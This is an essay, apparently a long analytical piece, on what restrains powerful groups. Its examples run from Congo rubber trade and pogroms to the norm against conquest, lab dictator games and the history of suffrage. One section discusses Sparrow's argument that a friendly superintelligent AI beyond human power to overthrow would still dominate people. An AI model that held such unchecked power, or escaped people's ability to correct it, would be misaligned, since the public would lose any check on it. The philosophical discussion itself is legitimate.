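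The producers responded by trading on credit, taking the middlemen's goods first and gathering what they owed afterwards. Suppose a village can gather rubber worth 100, and a raid costs the middlemen 20. If the rubber is already in store, the middlemen earn 80 by raiding and 60 by buying it with goods worth 40, so they raid. If the village has rubber worth only 10 in store, they lose 10 by raiding, so they do better to advance the goods and come back later. Until then, they have a reason to keep their debtors alive. When they return, they gain nothing by attacking, because the village is about to hand over the rubber anyway.

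Producers also demanded tribute from travelling traders. Leeson interprets this as a risk premium that the weaker side charged the stronger one for the danger of dealing with it. His account explains how such unequal parties could trade, but it doesn't establish how many middlemen raided anyway.

The arrangement worked because the middlemen wanted goods, such as rubber, that villagers could put off gathering. It offered no protection against people who wanted captives, because the villagers they wanted to seize were already there. Slave traders shipped more than five million people from the coast of west central Africa.

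A stronger power could also force people to produce. The Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his own from 1885 to 1908, demanded rubber from villages across the Congo basin. Its agents held women hostage until the men brought in their quota, and soldiers killed or mutilated people in villages that fell short. Withholding production had worked against the middlemen, who were passing through, but not against the Free State, which had permanent posts and a standing army. This restraint therefore depends on the size of the gap in power.

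The same is true of the ability to leave for another ruler or place. Russian landlords had long competed for peasants, who could once move between estates. The law code of 1649 bound peasants to their estates and let landlords recover runaways however long ago they had fled. The shortage of workers on plentiful land should have given peasants a good bargaining position, but it instead gave landlords a motive to stop them leaving, and the state had become strong enough to help.

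### Bad harvests and shaky governments

Christians and Jews differed in religion throughout European history, but violence against Jews came and went, so the religious difference alone can't explain it. Some of the variation followed the weather. Becker and Pascali cite a study of persecutions of Jews between 1100 and 1800 (Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, 2017) among the evidence that antisemitism responded to climatic shocks. The usual explanation is scapegoating, in which politicians deflect blame for hard times onto a minority.

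A bad harvest may not be enough on its own either. Becker and Pascali also summarise Grosfeld and colleagues' study of pogroms from 1800 to 1927 in the Pale of Settlement, the part of the Russian Empire where Jews had to live. Crop failures led to pogroms when they coincided with political turmoil, but not in calmer times. The pogroms occurred in places where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade.

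This can be reconciled with the German findings, in which Jews were safer where people needed them as lenders, because people value a lender mostly for future loans. In an ordinary bad year, a farmer who can't repay wants to stay on good terms with the person who may lend him next year's seed. If the government is also collapsing, he may doubt that there will be any lending next year, but he still owes the debt. The occupation that protects a minority in normal times can then make it a target. Jha's model is consistent with this, because people in a crisis care more about what they can seize now.

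A government that can keep order may therefore restrain a stronger group when trade no longer does, if it has a reason to protect the weaker one. In independent India, towns had fewer religious riots when more parties competed for power in their state. Jha, following the political scientist Steven Wilkinson, suggests that politicians in close contests need minority votes. The peaceful legacy of the medieval ports was greatest where party competition was weak, which suggests that local trust and state protection can substitute for each other.

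Both can fail together. Gujarat had low party competition and an approaching election in 2002, and many people regarded its government as complicit in the violence. A stronger state can better protect a minority from its neighbours, but it is also more able to persecute that minority itself. Spain's government expelled the Jews from the whole country, which a mob could hardly have done.

### Why conquest became rare

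No government stands above states, yet by Fazal's count the rate at which they lose their independence through violence has fallen close to zero since 1945. The United Nations Charter, which took effect that year, forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory. Many scholars think the decline reflects a norm against conquest, a shared belief that taking another country is illegitimate.

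Others think conquest stopped being worthwhile. Modern wealth depends less on land and more on skills and trade, which an invader can easily destroy. Nationalism has made foreign populations harder to rule. Nuclear weapons have made wars among the great powers far more dangerous, and many small states are now allied with a large one.

The two explanations are hard to separate because one country's belief in the norm against conquest can give another a practical reason to obey it. Saddam Hussein evidently didn't feel bound by the norm when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990. The Security Council authorised force, and an American-led coalition drove his army out within seven months of the invasion. The coalition had material motives too, since Kuwait and its neighbours held much of the world's oil. Iraq's defeat gave other would-be conquerors good reason to obey the norm even if they didn't believe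 in it.

The belief that conquest is wrong does seem to affect how strong states behave when they break the rule against it. Russia staged a referendum after seizing Crimea in 2014, although its troops already controlled the peninsula. A government that thought conquest was legitimate wouldn't need to pretend that the inhabitants had asked to be annexed. Strong states can also get what they want without annexing territory, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary.

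The norm has failed most clearly when nobody was willing to make sacrifices to enforce it. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975 and held it for 24 years, despite United Nations resolutions calling for its withdrawal. Several Western governments valued Indonesia as a Cold War partner, and East Timor had little to offer them.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a harder test. Russia claimed to annex four more Ukrainian regions that September, and the UN General Assembly condemned the claim by 143 votes to 5. Sanctions and Western weapons made the war much more expensive for Russia, but they didn't end it in its first three years. Largely because Russia has nuclear weapons, no coalition sent troops to fight for Ukraine, as one had for Kuwait. Outside powers can restrain a conqueror only if they can risk confronting it, so this protection weakens as the conqueror gets stronger.

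The norm against conquest also weakens if the states that enforce it lose interest in doing so. In January 2025, shortly before returning to the American presidency, Donald Trump declined to rule out military or economic coercion to gain control of Greenland and the Panama Canal. The norm had relied heavily on American power, so even without a conquest, other states could reasonably wonder whether the United States would keep defending a rule that its president treated as optional.

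### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The two governments had very different values and were already rivals. Some people in the West thought the United States should use its advantage while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for instance, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. The United States neither attacked nor issued such an ultimatum.

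Bargaining theory gives a reason to expect an attack, because a side about to lose its advantage may prefer to fight at once. But American leaders didn't know how soon they would lose theirs. In July 1949, the month before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

The advantage was also smaller than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty two years later, with only a few dozen aircraft able to carry them. A secret military study in May 1949 estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. It concluded that the attack wouldn't by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of western Europe. By that estimate, the United States couldn't impose its will without sacrifices it was unwilling to make, so power was not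 unequal in the full sense. The Soviet government didn't behave as if it were at America's mercy. It blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and the Americans and their allies responded by flying in food and coal.

Moral conviction probably mattered as well. NSC 68, a secret policy paper written for President Truman in 1950, rejected a preventive war on both practical and moral grounds. It said that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union give in and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Because both reasons favored restraint, we can't tell from the outcome which was decisive. To isolate the effect of conviction, we would need a case in which the stronger side refused to attack even though attacking would have been easy, profitable and safe.

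Occupied Japan comes somewhat closer. Japan had surrendered unconditionally and disarmed, and an American general had final authority over its government. The United States wrote much of a new constitution that guaranteed equality of the sexes. It ended the occupation in 1952 but kept its bases, and kept Okinawa for another twenty years. American leaders had said during the war that they wanted no territory, and they kept their word in most of the country by leaving. They also wanted a prosperous ally against the Soviet Union and China, and ruling tens of millions of resentful people would have been expensive.

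Unlike the other restraints, conviction doesn't require the weaker side to be useful, mobile or well defended, so it could in principle survive any gap in power. But these cases provide less evidence for it than for any other restraint, because the strong side nearly always had a selfish reason to hold back too.

| Restraint | What it depends on | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work | Others can't seize or copy it, and they share in the gains | Competitors learn to do the work, or a few people keep the profits |
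| Ruler's stake in output | The ruler wants revenue, expects to stay and needs these people's labour | A short expected reign, aims that matter more than revenue, or replacement workers |
| Withheld production | The goods don't exist until the weaker side makes them | Forced labour, hostage-taking or a market for captives |
| Exit option | Somewhere to go, and a ruler who can't stop people leaving | Closed borders and laws that tie people to the land |
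| State protection | A government that can keep order and gains by protecting the minority | Political turmoil, especially after a bad harvest, or a government that turns on the minority |
| Outside powers | Other states that are willing and able to punish a conqueror | A conqueror too dangerous to confront, or enforcers who lose interest |
| Cost of fighting | The weaker side can still do serious harm | A decisive military advantage |
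| Conviction | Leaders, or people they must answer to, think domination is wrong | New leaders, or a belief that the victims don't count |

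## Judging whether unequal power must produce tyranny

Every restraint that has held strong groups back can fail, but this does not prove that very unequal power must end in tyranny. Some people who make that claim mean that the weaker party already lives under a tyranny, however well the stronger one behaves. Good behaviour can't refute this view, because it is about what freedom is. Others mean that people with unchecked power come to abuse it, which is a prediction that evidence can count against.

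### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that people might one day survive only if computers allowed it, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about this have since asked how to build an AI system that would stay friendly. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a friendly system wouldn't solve the problem, because people would still be in the position of pets, even with a kind owner.

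His argument has three premises.

1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will, as Pettit holds.
2. A superintelligent AI could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. Sparrow doesn't defend this premise. He takes it from the writers he is criticising, who mostly treat it as obvious.
3. Making an AI friendly changes what it wants to do, but not what it is able to do.

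Sparrow's argument implies that people living alongside a friendly superintelligent AI would not be free. Domination here means having the power to interfere with people, whether or not the AI uses it, so his argument is not a prediction that the AI would ever hurt anyone. Sparrow thinks the loss of freedom is reason enough to reconsider research into such AI, though he allows that in some circumstances people perhaps should agree to become pets.

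He also describes harms that occur without any interference. People who know that someone can hurt them on a whim try to guess what that person wants, take care not to annoy him, and find it hard to make plans. Sparrow expects many women and employees to recognise this experience. A historian who counted only acts of domination would miss these harms. But they come from fear, and people with good reason to trust the AI might feel little fear, though Sparrow would say they were still unfree.

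### What could force a ruler to listen

Pettit's own theory suggests a reply. Governments interfere with their citizens constantly, yet he thinks a well-run republic doesn't dominate anyone. On his account, people are dominated only if the powerful can interfere with them arbitrarily, which means without regard to their interests and opinions. Power that has to track those interests is compatible with freedom. Perhaps an AI system that asked people what they wanted, and then did it, would meet this standard.

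Sparrow answers that such a system would listen only by choice. He says power must be "hostage to reason", which means that a government must justify itself to its citizens and that something must be able to stop it if they remain unconvinced. The ultimate check is the citizens' ability to overthrow the government. If nobody could overthrow the AI, it would consult people only for as long as it wanted to.

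Courts and elections don't obviously escape this problem. A judge can restrain a president only if soldiers and officials obey the judge, so the court's power depends on people who could refuse to serve the president. A rival power could also restrain a ruler, but it would have to be strong enough and have some reason to care about the people at risk. Such help can also come late, as it did in East Timor, which waited 24 years for it.

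The remaining candidate is the AI's own design. Some writers say that a truly friendly AI would never come to want to harm humanity. Sparrow replies that even if it never did, people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He would accept only a design that made it impossible for the system ever to want this. He doubts that anyone could build one, and he isn't sure that something so constrained would count as an agent. Such a system would also be dangerous because its permanently fixed idea of human interests might be wrong.

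Sparrow's test is too demanding, and Dowding's objection to Pettit also applies to it. Citizens who can overthrow their government can also drive out a minority, so the power meant to protect freedom would destroy it.

A defender of Sparrow could reply that millions of citizens would have to agree before acting, and that the intended victims could argue with them, while an AI could act alone and at once. This difference is real, but it mostly concerns how likely the stronger party is to use its power. If likelihood counts, an AI that was almost certain never to turn on people would dominate them less than one that might do so tomorrow. Sparrow is right that kindness doesn't make people free in Pettit's sense, but he is less convincing when he calls the result disastrous whether or not the AI is friendly.

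### What despots do with power

Anthropology, as well as philosophy, can help show whether powerful people usually become tyrants. In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction*, Betzig examined accounts of how people resolved conflicts in more than a hundred societies to test the Darwinian idea that human beings evolved to reproduce. If that idea is right, people who can get their way in conflicts should use this power to leave more descendants. In traditional societies, despotic power and unequal reproduction were highly correlated, and despots used their position to benefit themselves and their relatives.

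This evidence shows how despots use power, but not how often powerful rulers become despots. Imagine 100 societies, of which 40 have a chief strong enough to do as he likes. Twenty of these chiefs are despots with many wives and children, and the other 20 rule fairly and have ordinary families. Despotism would be perfectly correlated with having many children, even though only half of the powerful chiefs were despots. To find that proportion, a researcher would also have to count the chiefs who could have abused their power but didn't.

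Betzig's result helps explain why people would be tempted to abuse power. A ruler who already has plenty to eat can still want more wives, or better positions for his sons, so being rich and secure doesn't remove the motive.

### Foragers who gang up on bullies

Boehm (1999) argues in *Hierarchy in the Forest* that for most of human history, until about 12,000 years ago, people lived in small bands with no chiefs, no social classes and very little central leadership. He thinks humans are just as inclined to dominate each other as chimpanzees, gorillas and bonobos, which all live in hierarchies. In his account, foragers stayed equal because the weaker members of a band united to keep down anyone who tried to rule them, an arrangement he calls a reverse dominance hierarchy.

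*Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal and assassination as ways to resist dominant leaders. Excerpts from a 1993 article by Boehm, on the P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* page, give examples of killings. The !Kung of southern Africa sometimes executed extremely aggressive men. Aboriginal people in parts of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, killed men who tried to dominate them. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who was making his own deals with outsiders. Among the Hadza of East Africa, one man alone could kill an aggressor by stealth with little risk to himself.

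Apes also form coalitions against bullies, but Boehm, in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, suggests that hunting weapons and language let humans go much further. A weak man with a spear could kill a strong one from a distance. Language let people gossip, so a man who bullied others one at a time, out of sight, could no longer count on keeping it secret from the rest of the band.

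They also had to agree almost unanimously. Suppose one man in a band of twelve is a bully, and seven of the others decide to punish him while four defend him. The result is a fight of seven against five, which could do more damage than the bully had. If all eleven turn on him, he has no allies and there is hardly a fight.

Boehm surveyed 48 societies, from foraging bands to settled chiefdoms, and found good evidence that some of them deliberately controlled their leaders. His claims about prehistory are less certain because he infers them from recent foragers and the behaviour of apes, which he admits anyone writing about Paleolithic politics has to do.

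The sample of egalitarian bands is also selected on the outcome. A band whose bully won would no longer look egalitarian, so we can't learn how often the coalition lost by studying only egalitarian bands.

The equality also had limits. Boehm says there were no dominators "outside the family", and that equality often applied more to men than to women. Men had reason to help another man threatened by a bully, because they feared the same treatment. They didn't have that reason to help a woman threatened by her husband, so she could rely on them only if they cared how he treated her.

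Boehm found a way of preventing unequal power, which is different from strong people choosing to hold back. A bully may be stronger than any other man in the band, but the others together can do to him whatever he does to them, so he never has unequal power over the band in the sense used here. Boehm's finding counts against the idea that the human urge to dominate always ends in tyranny, but we can't infer from it how someone would behave if no coalition could beat him.

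The band itself is a better case of overwhelming power, since it can kill any of its members and none of them can do the same to it. Boehm writes that even in the smallest band, people who seriously break its rules may be killed. Yet the band seems not to have tyrannised most of its members. One likely reason is that each man in the coalition knew he could be its next target, so he had an interest in keeping its demands reasonable. A separate ruling group lacks that interest because its members never expect to be targets.

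Most societies did eventually become hierarchical. By about 5,000 years ago, more and more people were living in chiefdoms, whose leaders inherited their privileges, and some chiefdoms grew into despotic states. Boehm notes that a community can easily kill a leader who has no bodyguards or police. If a ruler has fifty armed guards, his subjects need a much larger coalition, and anyone who tries to organise one may be killed before it forms. Boehm regards modern democracies as a partial return to equality and thinks the possibility of rebellion ultimately protects their citizens' freedom.

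So his evidence supports the more limited conclusion that equality lasts where the weak can form a coalition able to win. He says the weak must keep dominating the strong to stay equal. Sparrow relies on the same ability when he calls overthrow the ultimate check on governments. Neither gives people a reason to feel safe under a ruler they couldn't defeat even if they all acted together.

### Dictators in the laboratory

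When a ruler behaves badly, historians often can't tell whether power changed him or he sought power because he was already ruthless. Experimenters can separate these explanations by assigning power at random.

The simplest such experiment is the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to share with another player, who has no say. Dictators typically give away an average of about 20%. About a third give nothing, and about a fifth split the money equally. Most people with complete power over the outcome therefore give up something, though usually much less than half.

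Refusing to share a windfall isn't domination, however, because the other player loses nothing she already had. Some versions of the dictator game come closer by letting the dictator take money from the other player as well as give it. The economist Christoph Engel reported in a 2011 meta-analysis of dictator experiments that the option to take made no significant difference. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, Zhang and Ortmann re-examined his analysis in 2014 and found it robust in most respects, but in their version the option to take clearly reduced giving.

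One explanation is that people judge their behaviour against the worst thing they could have done. A dictator who keeps everything may feel mean if she could only have given, but fairly decent if she could also have robbed the other player.

People also give about half as much in a dictator game when even the experimenters can't tell who gave what. So some of the giving in an ordinary dictator game comes from a wish to look good, which a ruler who doesn't care about his reputation won't share.

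People also differ in how much they give. An analysis of nearly 15,000 players found that women gave about 4 percentage points more than men on average. The difference was only 2.5 points when the recipient was an anonymous individual instead of a charity. That is far too small to predict how a particular man or woman would behave.

### Leaders with more followers and more options

A dictator in these games has complete power, but over very little. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested what happens when that power grows. For their first experiment, they recruited 478 Swiss business students and picked 162 at random as leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and made a single anonymous choice, from three or four options, that set what everyone in the group earned.

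With one follower, the default option gave the leader 220 points and the follower 190. A generous option gave the leader 10 fewer points than the default and the follower 20 more. A selfish option gave the leader 50 more and the follower 60 fewer. Some leaders also had a fourth, more selfish option, which gave them 150 more than the default and the follower 180 fewer. When there were three followers, they split the same total losses. The table shows how likely leaders were to choose one of the selfish options.

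| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Leaders with the most power were twice as likely as those with the least to enrich themselves at their followers' expense. The leaders were selected at random, so selfish people seeking the more powerful positions cannot explain the difference.

The second experiment followed 168 leaders through fifteen decisions. Beforehand, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do and told them the result. Only about 3% had chosen the selfish option. All leaders began with one follower and three options. The researchers gave 72 of them two more followers after five rounds and a fourth option after ten.

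Most leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader wouldn't choose the selfish option. Of these leaders, 44 of the 94 whose power stayed the same never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 13 of the 67 who gained power. People who scored high on honesty in a personality test were less selfish at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of gaining power.

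Gaining power had more than twice as large an effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone. The researchers measured the hormone but didn't change anyone's level, so something else about these leaders could explain the difference. Mead et al. (2018) also start from the observation that not everyone misuses power, and suggest that power may inflate a sense of entitlement most in people with high testosterone.

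Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts. In their model, leaders feel guilty when they take more than others think acceptable, and power reduces that guilt. A leader who would gain 50 points from the selfish option but feel guilt as unpleasant as losing 60 would refuse it. The fourth option triples both figures, to 150 and 180, so he would refuse that too unless power had reduced his guilt.

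But guilt may not grow in proportion to the harm. If breaking the rule at all feels as bad as losing 100 points, the same leader will refuse to break it for 50 points but do so for 150. Power would then have tempted him more without corrupting him. The second experiment gives this reading some support. When leaders gained two more followers, the chance that they would act selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose only from 20% to 25%, which could have been luck. When they also gained the fourth option, which tripled the prize, the chance rose to 39%. Having more followers may also have made leaders feel less guilty, because a total loss of 60 points is only 20 each when three people share it.

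The experiments also had no group with equal power. Even the weakest leader had complete control over someone who couldn't respond. The results therefore compare larger and smaller amounts of unchecked power, and can't show what would happen if the followers could refuse or retaliate.

The 78% figure is a poor forecast for real rulers. The students were about 21 years old, and the selfish option in the second experiment earned them about an extra dollar a round. Higher stakes may make people less selfish, because they would do more harm, or more selfish, because they would gain more. The leaders never met their followers in those roles, had no reputation to protect and faced no revolt, all of which probably made selfishness easier. But real rulers have often fought for their positions, which the students hadn't, and years in office among flatterers could change a person more than an hour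 in a laboratory.

### What good rulers and good rules can do

Even with three followers, four options and no possibility of punishment, 22% of leaders in the first experiment didn't choose to profit at their followers' expense, so unchecked power doesn't make abuse certain. But people who depend on having a decent ruler usually have to find another when he dies. If each new ruler independently had a 90% chance of being decent, the chance of getting ten decent rulers in a row would be about 35%. This is the best argument that unchecked power eventually leads to tyranny. It holds only if the power stays unchecked each time it changes hands, which people can sometimes prevent.

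Choosing rulers more carefully would help, but the honesty result suggests it wouldn't be enough. Bendahan and colleagues recommend limiting what leaders are free to do. In their first experiment, giving leaders fewer followers and options halved the rate of selfish choices without improving anyone's character. These limits work whether power corrupts leaders or merely tempts them, because they reduce what a leader can gain by behaving badly.

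In the laboratory, though, the experimenters enforced the limits, and leaders couldn't add a fourth option. A president can try to ignore the constitution, and whether he succeeds depends on what other people do. A clear rule helps them act together. If the law requires a president to leave after two terms, everyone can see when he has broken it, and each opponent has some reason to expect that others will resist too. Foragers could reach that kind of agreement through gossip, but millions of strangers need elections, courts and a free press to learn when their ruler has gone too far and how many others object. These institutions can help scattered opponents form a coalition, but they can't make it strong enough to win if the ruler no longer needs anyone's obedience.

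## Explaining how excluded groups gained and lost the vote

At most 3% of people in England could vote in 1830. By 1928 nearly every adult could, although the people without votes had never defeated the landowners and merchants who controlled Parliament. Ruling groups in much of western Europe also gave up power to people they had excluded for centuries.

People in power may have extended the vote because they feared a revolt, or because one faction expected the new voters to support it against its rivals. They may also have come to believe that excluding people was wrong. If fear was decisive, we would expect the vote to have followed unrest and gone to people who could start a revolution. If competition was decisive, even a peaceful group could have gained the vote, provided that some faction expected its support. Conviction is easiest to recognise when powerful people make sacrifices for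 a group that can neither threaten nor reward them.

### Why the poor wanted votes instead of promises

Fear alone doesn't explain why a ruling class would extend the vote, since it could have handed out money instead and stopped paying once the danger had passed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that money often wouldn't have satisfied the poor because the payments could be stopped. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) listed the paper among the work on institutional change by that year's winners of the economics prize.

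In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority that can always win a revolution, though the fighting destroys some or all of the country's wealth. In quiet years it would destroy everything, so nobody revolts. Occasionally, perhaps after a slump or a lost war, enough wealth would survive to make a revolution worthwhile. The rich then choose whether to extend the vote or only pay a tax to the poor, and after that the poor decide whether to revolt.

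Suppose 80 poor people each produce 10 a year and 20 rich people each produce 160. A tax can take at most half of all income, because at a higher rate people would switch to work the government can't tax. The government divides the proceeds equally among all 100 people. A revolution in a dangerous year would destroy 60% of the country's wealth and give the rest to the poor.

| | Each poor person's yearly income | Each rich person's yearly income |
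|---|---|---|
| The rich rule and pay no tax | 10 | 160 |
| Everyone pays the maximum tax | 25 | 100 |
| After a revolution | 20 | 0 |

In a year when the poor threaten to revolt, a poor person compares her options over ten years. A revolution would bring her 20 a year, or 200 in all. The rich offer instead to pay the maximum tax this year and promise to keep paying it. But if the threat returns only one year in five, they will have a reason to keep that promise only in those years. She can then expect 25 this year and an average of 13 in each of the next nine, or 142 in all. The rich have a commitment problem because they cannot make their promise credible, so she would do better to revolt.

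If the rich extend the vote instead, the poor majority can set the maximum tax every year. That brings a poor person 250, so she doesn't revolt, and the rich keep 100 a year instead of nothing. She can trust the vote because the tax no longer depends on whether the rich want to pay.

The model implies, oddly, that poor people who threaten the rich constantly may get money but no vote. If the danger of revolution returns four years in five, the rich will have to pay four years in five, so a poor person can expect 25 now and an average of 22 a year afterwards. That comes to 223, which is enough to prevent a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote.

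Germany is a doubtful example. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski (2009) points out that Germany introduced a broad male franchise at unification, so Acemoglu and Robinson have to argue that those votes had little effect. He also cites evidence that the German welfare programmes redistributed very little. Russia gives the model mixed support. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2017) found that during the reforms of the 1860s, peasants got less representation in districts with a history of unrest, as the model predicts. But later redistribution didn't fit the argument about commitment.

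The model also assumes that the rich can't take the vote back. If nothing stopped them, giving people the vote would be no more believable than making them a promise. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption by saying that it is relatively hard to exclude people who have already formed parties. Yet France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, and in 1850 a new law took it away from 2.8 million of them.

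### Burning haystacks and the Reform Act

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began a wave of riots that spread across much of southern and eastern England. They smashed threshing machines, burned haystacks and sent farmers threatening letters from a mythical "Captain Swing". The riots peaked between two general elections. The second, in 1831, was effectively a referendum on a parliamentary reform bill that the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed.

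Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, located 2,818 of these riots and counted how many took place within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Between the two elections, the average share of seats that Whigs and their radical allies won in a constituency rose from 43% to 57%. They did better where more riots had taken place nearby. The riots account for about 5 of those 14 percentage points in the simplest estimate and for the whole increase in others, including one based on each constituency's distance by road from the village where the riots began.

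The riots were not associated with how the same places had voted in 1830, before most of the riots happened, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. This is good evidence that seeing the violence at close range changed how people voted. The rioters gained very little. The authorities hanged 19 of them and sent nearly 500 to Australia. The Reform Act of 1832 then raised the share of the population that could vote from 2–3% to 4–6%, but farm labourers remained excluded.

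Britain's 1832 Reform Act fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model poorly. In the model, the elite must give the vote to the people who threaten revolution, but in 1832 fear seems to have persuaded the elite to recruit propertied men as allies against the poor. The prime minister, Earl Grey, opposed universal suffrage and said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution."

Fear also seems to have influenced voters more than politicians. The bill had passed a crucial vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that petitions and peaceful meetings influenced members of Parliament more than urban violence did, and that rural riots had no effect. Some members also supported the bill because their counties stood to gain seats. Because the bill passed by a single vote, any of these influences could have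 decided the result. Unrest mattered again in May 1832, when Grey resigned because the House of Lords opposed the bill. After riots in industrial cities, the king promised to create enough new lords to pass it if necessary.

Evidence from other countries also supports the view that elites extended the vote out of fear. Przeworski, using data on the whole world since representative government began, concludes that the poorer classes fought their way into politics. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested whether revolutions abroad prompted suffrage reforms in Europe between 1820 and 1938. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75% higher odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. For a country that otherwise had a 4% chance of reform,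 this would mean a chance of about 7%.

A foreign revolution is useful for this test because local politicians usually didn't cause it. But news of a revolution spreads ideas as well as fear. The link was strongest between countries that were close together or spoke similar languages, which we would expect whether neighbouring elites were frightened, persuaded or both.

### Looking for allies

Many women gained the vote without threatening a revolution. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but Acemoglu and Robinson don't think the suffragettes could have overthrown the government. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage in Britain mostly to changing values and suggest it did less than working-class suffrage to redistribute money from rich to poor.

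In *Women & the Vote*, Teele (2020) puts more weight on political competition. In 44% of the countries that enfranchised women, women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it. Teele argues that in these countries, politicians who faced competition supported reform if they thought women would vote for their party. A conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage in another 28%, so local party competition can't be the whole explanation there.

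Politicians could use the same reasoning to deny women the vote. The French Senate rejected women's suffrage in 1922, partly because anticlerical politicians expected Catholic women to vote for the right. French women did not get the vote until 1944. But DuBois, in *Woman Suffrage and the Left*, points out that in the overwhelming majority of cases, a women's movement had demanded the vote before the government conceded it. Such a movement can persuade some politicians that women deserve the vote and others that making enemies of women would be unwise.

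Competition may also explain why men gained the vote. Lizzeri and Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that Britain's elite stood to gain from a larger electorate because it would lead politicians to spend less on favours and more on public goods.

Suppose a politician has 100 to spend and ten people can vote. He can give six of them favours worth about 17 each, or build a sewer worth 12 to everyone. The six prefer the favours, so he wins by offering those. But before voters know which six he will choose, each can expect only 10, so all ten would be better off if politicians had to build the sewer. If 100 people could vote, he would have to divide the 100 among 51 of them, giving each less than 2, and the sewer would win more votes. The original ten therefore gain by letting the other ninety vote.

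One piece of evidence for this theory is that public health spending rose after suffrage reforms. Przeworski is sceptical of inferring causes from the taxes and spending that followed reform, because what follows a reform isn't necessarily a consequence of it. Basu, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Democratizing from Within*, add that politicians on the left had more reason to favour a broad franchise, since new voters were more likely to support them.

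In a related theory, an elite shares power because it needs contributions from other people. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* describes versions in which the elite can't finance a valuable public project alone. War creates such a need, since governments require soldiers and taxes, but the evidence that it leads to reform is mixed. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war triggered reform, while Przeworski found that the size of a country's army never made a difference.

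Britain's Second Reform Act shows how hard it can be to tell whether politicians extended the vote to compete for supporters or because they feared unrest. In 1866 the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli helped to defeat a modest Liberal reform bill, and the next year he passed a more radical one. The Act increased the electorate by 145% in the towns, where Conservatives were weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where they were strong, and they lost the next election. These results count against the Act being a bid for new voters, although Disraeli's reversal looks like one. Acemoglu and Robinson think that unrest had convinced both parties that reform was inevitable, and that the parties competed only to shape it.

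The concession seems to have reduced the danger. *Ballot or Bullet* (2022) compared towns by how many men gained the vote and found that extending the franchise reduced social violence, partly by giving people more political influence.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

The history of slavery supports conviction as an explanation more strongly than the history of the vote does. British merchants were among the world's largest slave traders when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. The navy then patrolled the West African coast until the 1860s, seizing about 1,600 ships and freeing some 150,000 people. More than 1,500 sailors died, mostly from disease. Britain also paid Spain £400,000 to sign a treaty against the trade.

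The captives on those ships could not threaten London and had no votes to offer. Commercial interest may explain part of the campaign, since British planters who could no longer buy captives from Africa wanted to stop their rivals in Cuba and Brazil from doing so. But if Parliament had mainly wanted to help its planters, it could have lifted its own ban and saved the expense of the patrols.

Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792. In the years around 1830, the average English constituency sent Parliament 2.5 petitions against slavery, compared with 1.7 for parliamentary reform, according to Aidt and Franck's data. Many of the petitioners were evangelical Christians and religious dissenters who had no economic stake in ending slavery.

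Slavery in the colonies ended for more mixed reasons. As many as 60,000 enslaved people joined a revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and some politicians concluded that slavery would end in bloodshed if Parliament didn't end it first. The Reform Act had also removed seats that planters and their friends controlled and given new ones to towns where abolitionists were strong. Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833. It paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and gave nothing to the freed people, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners without pay until 1838.

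Abolitionist conviction was sincere enough to survive decades of expense, but it was narrow. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the extra tariff on sugar grown by slaves abroad, so British shoppers helped finance the slave trade that their navy was fighting. People who thought it was wrong to buy Africans also didn't necessarily object to taking Māori land, and the navy was still patrolling against the slave trade when British troops invaded the Waikato in 1863.

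### How Black southerners lost the vote

The American Civil War freed about four million enslaved people. In 1867 a Republican Congress put most of the defeated southern states under military rule and had the army register Black men to vote. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. About 2,000 Black men held public office in the South during this period, known as Reconstruction.

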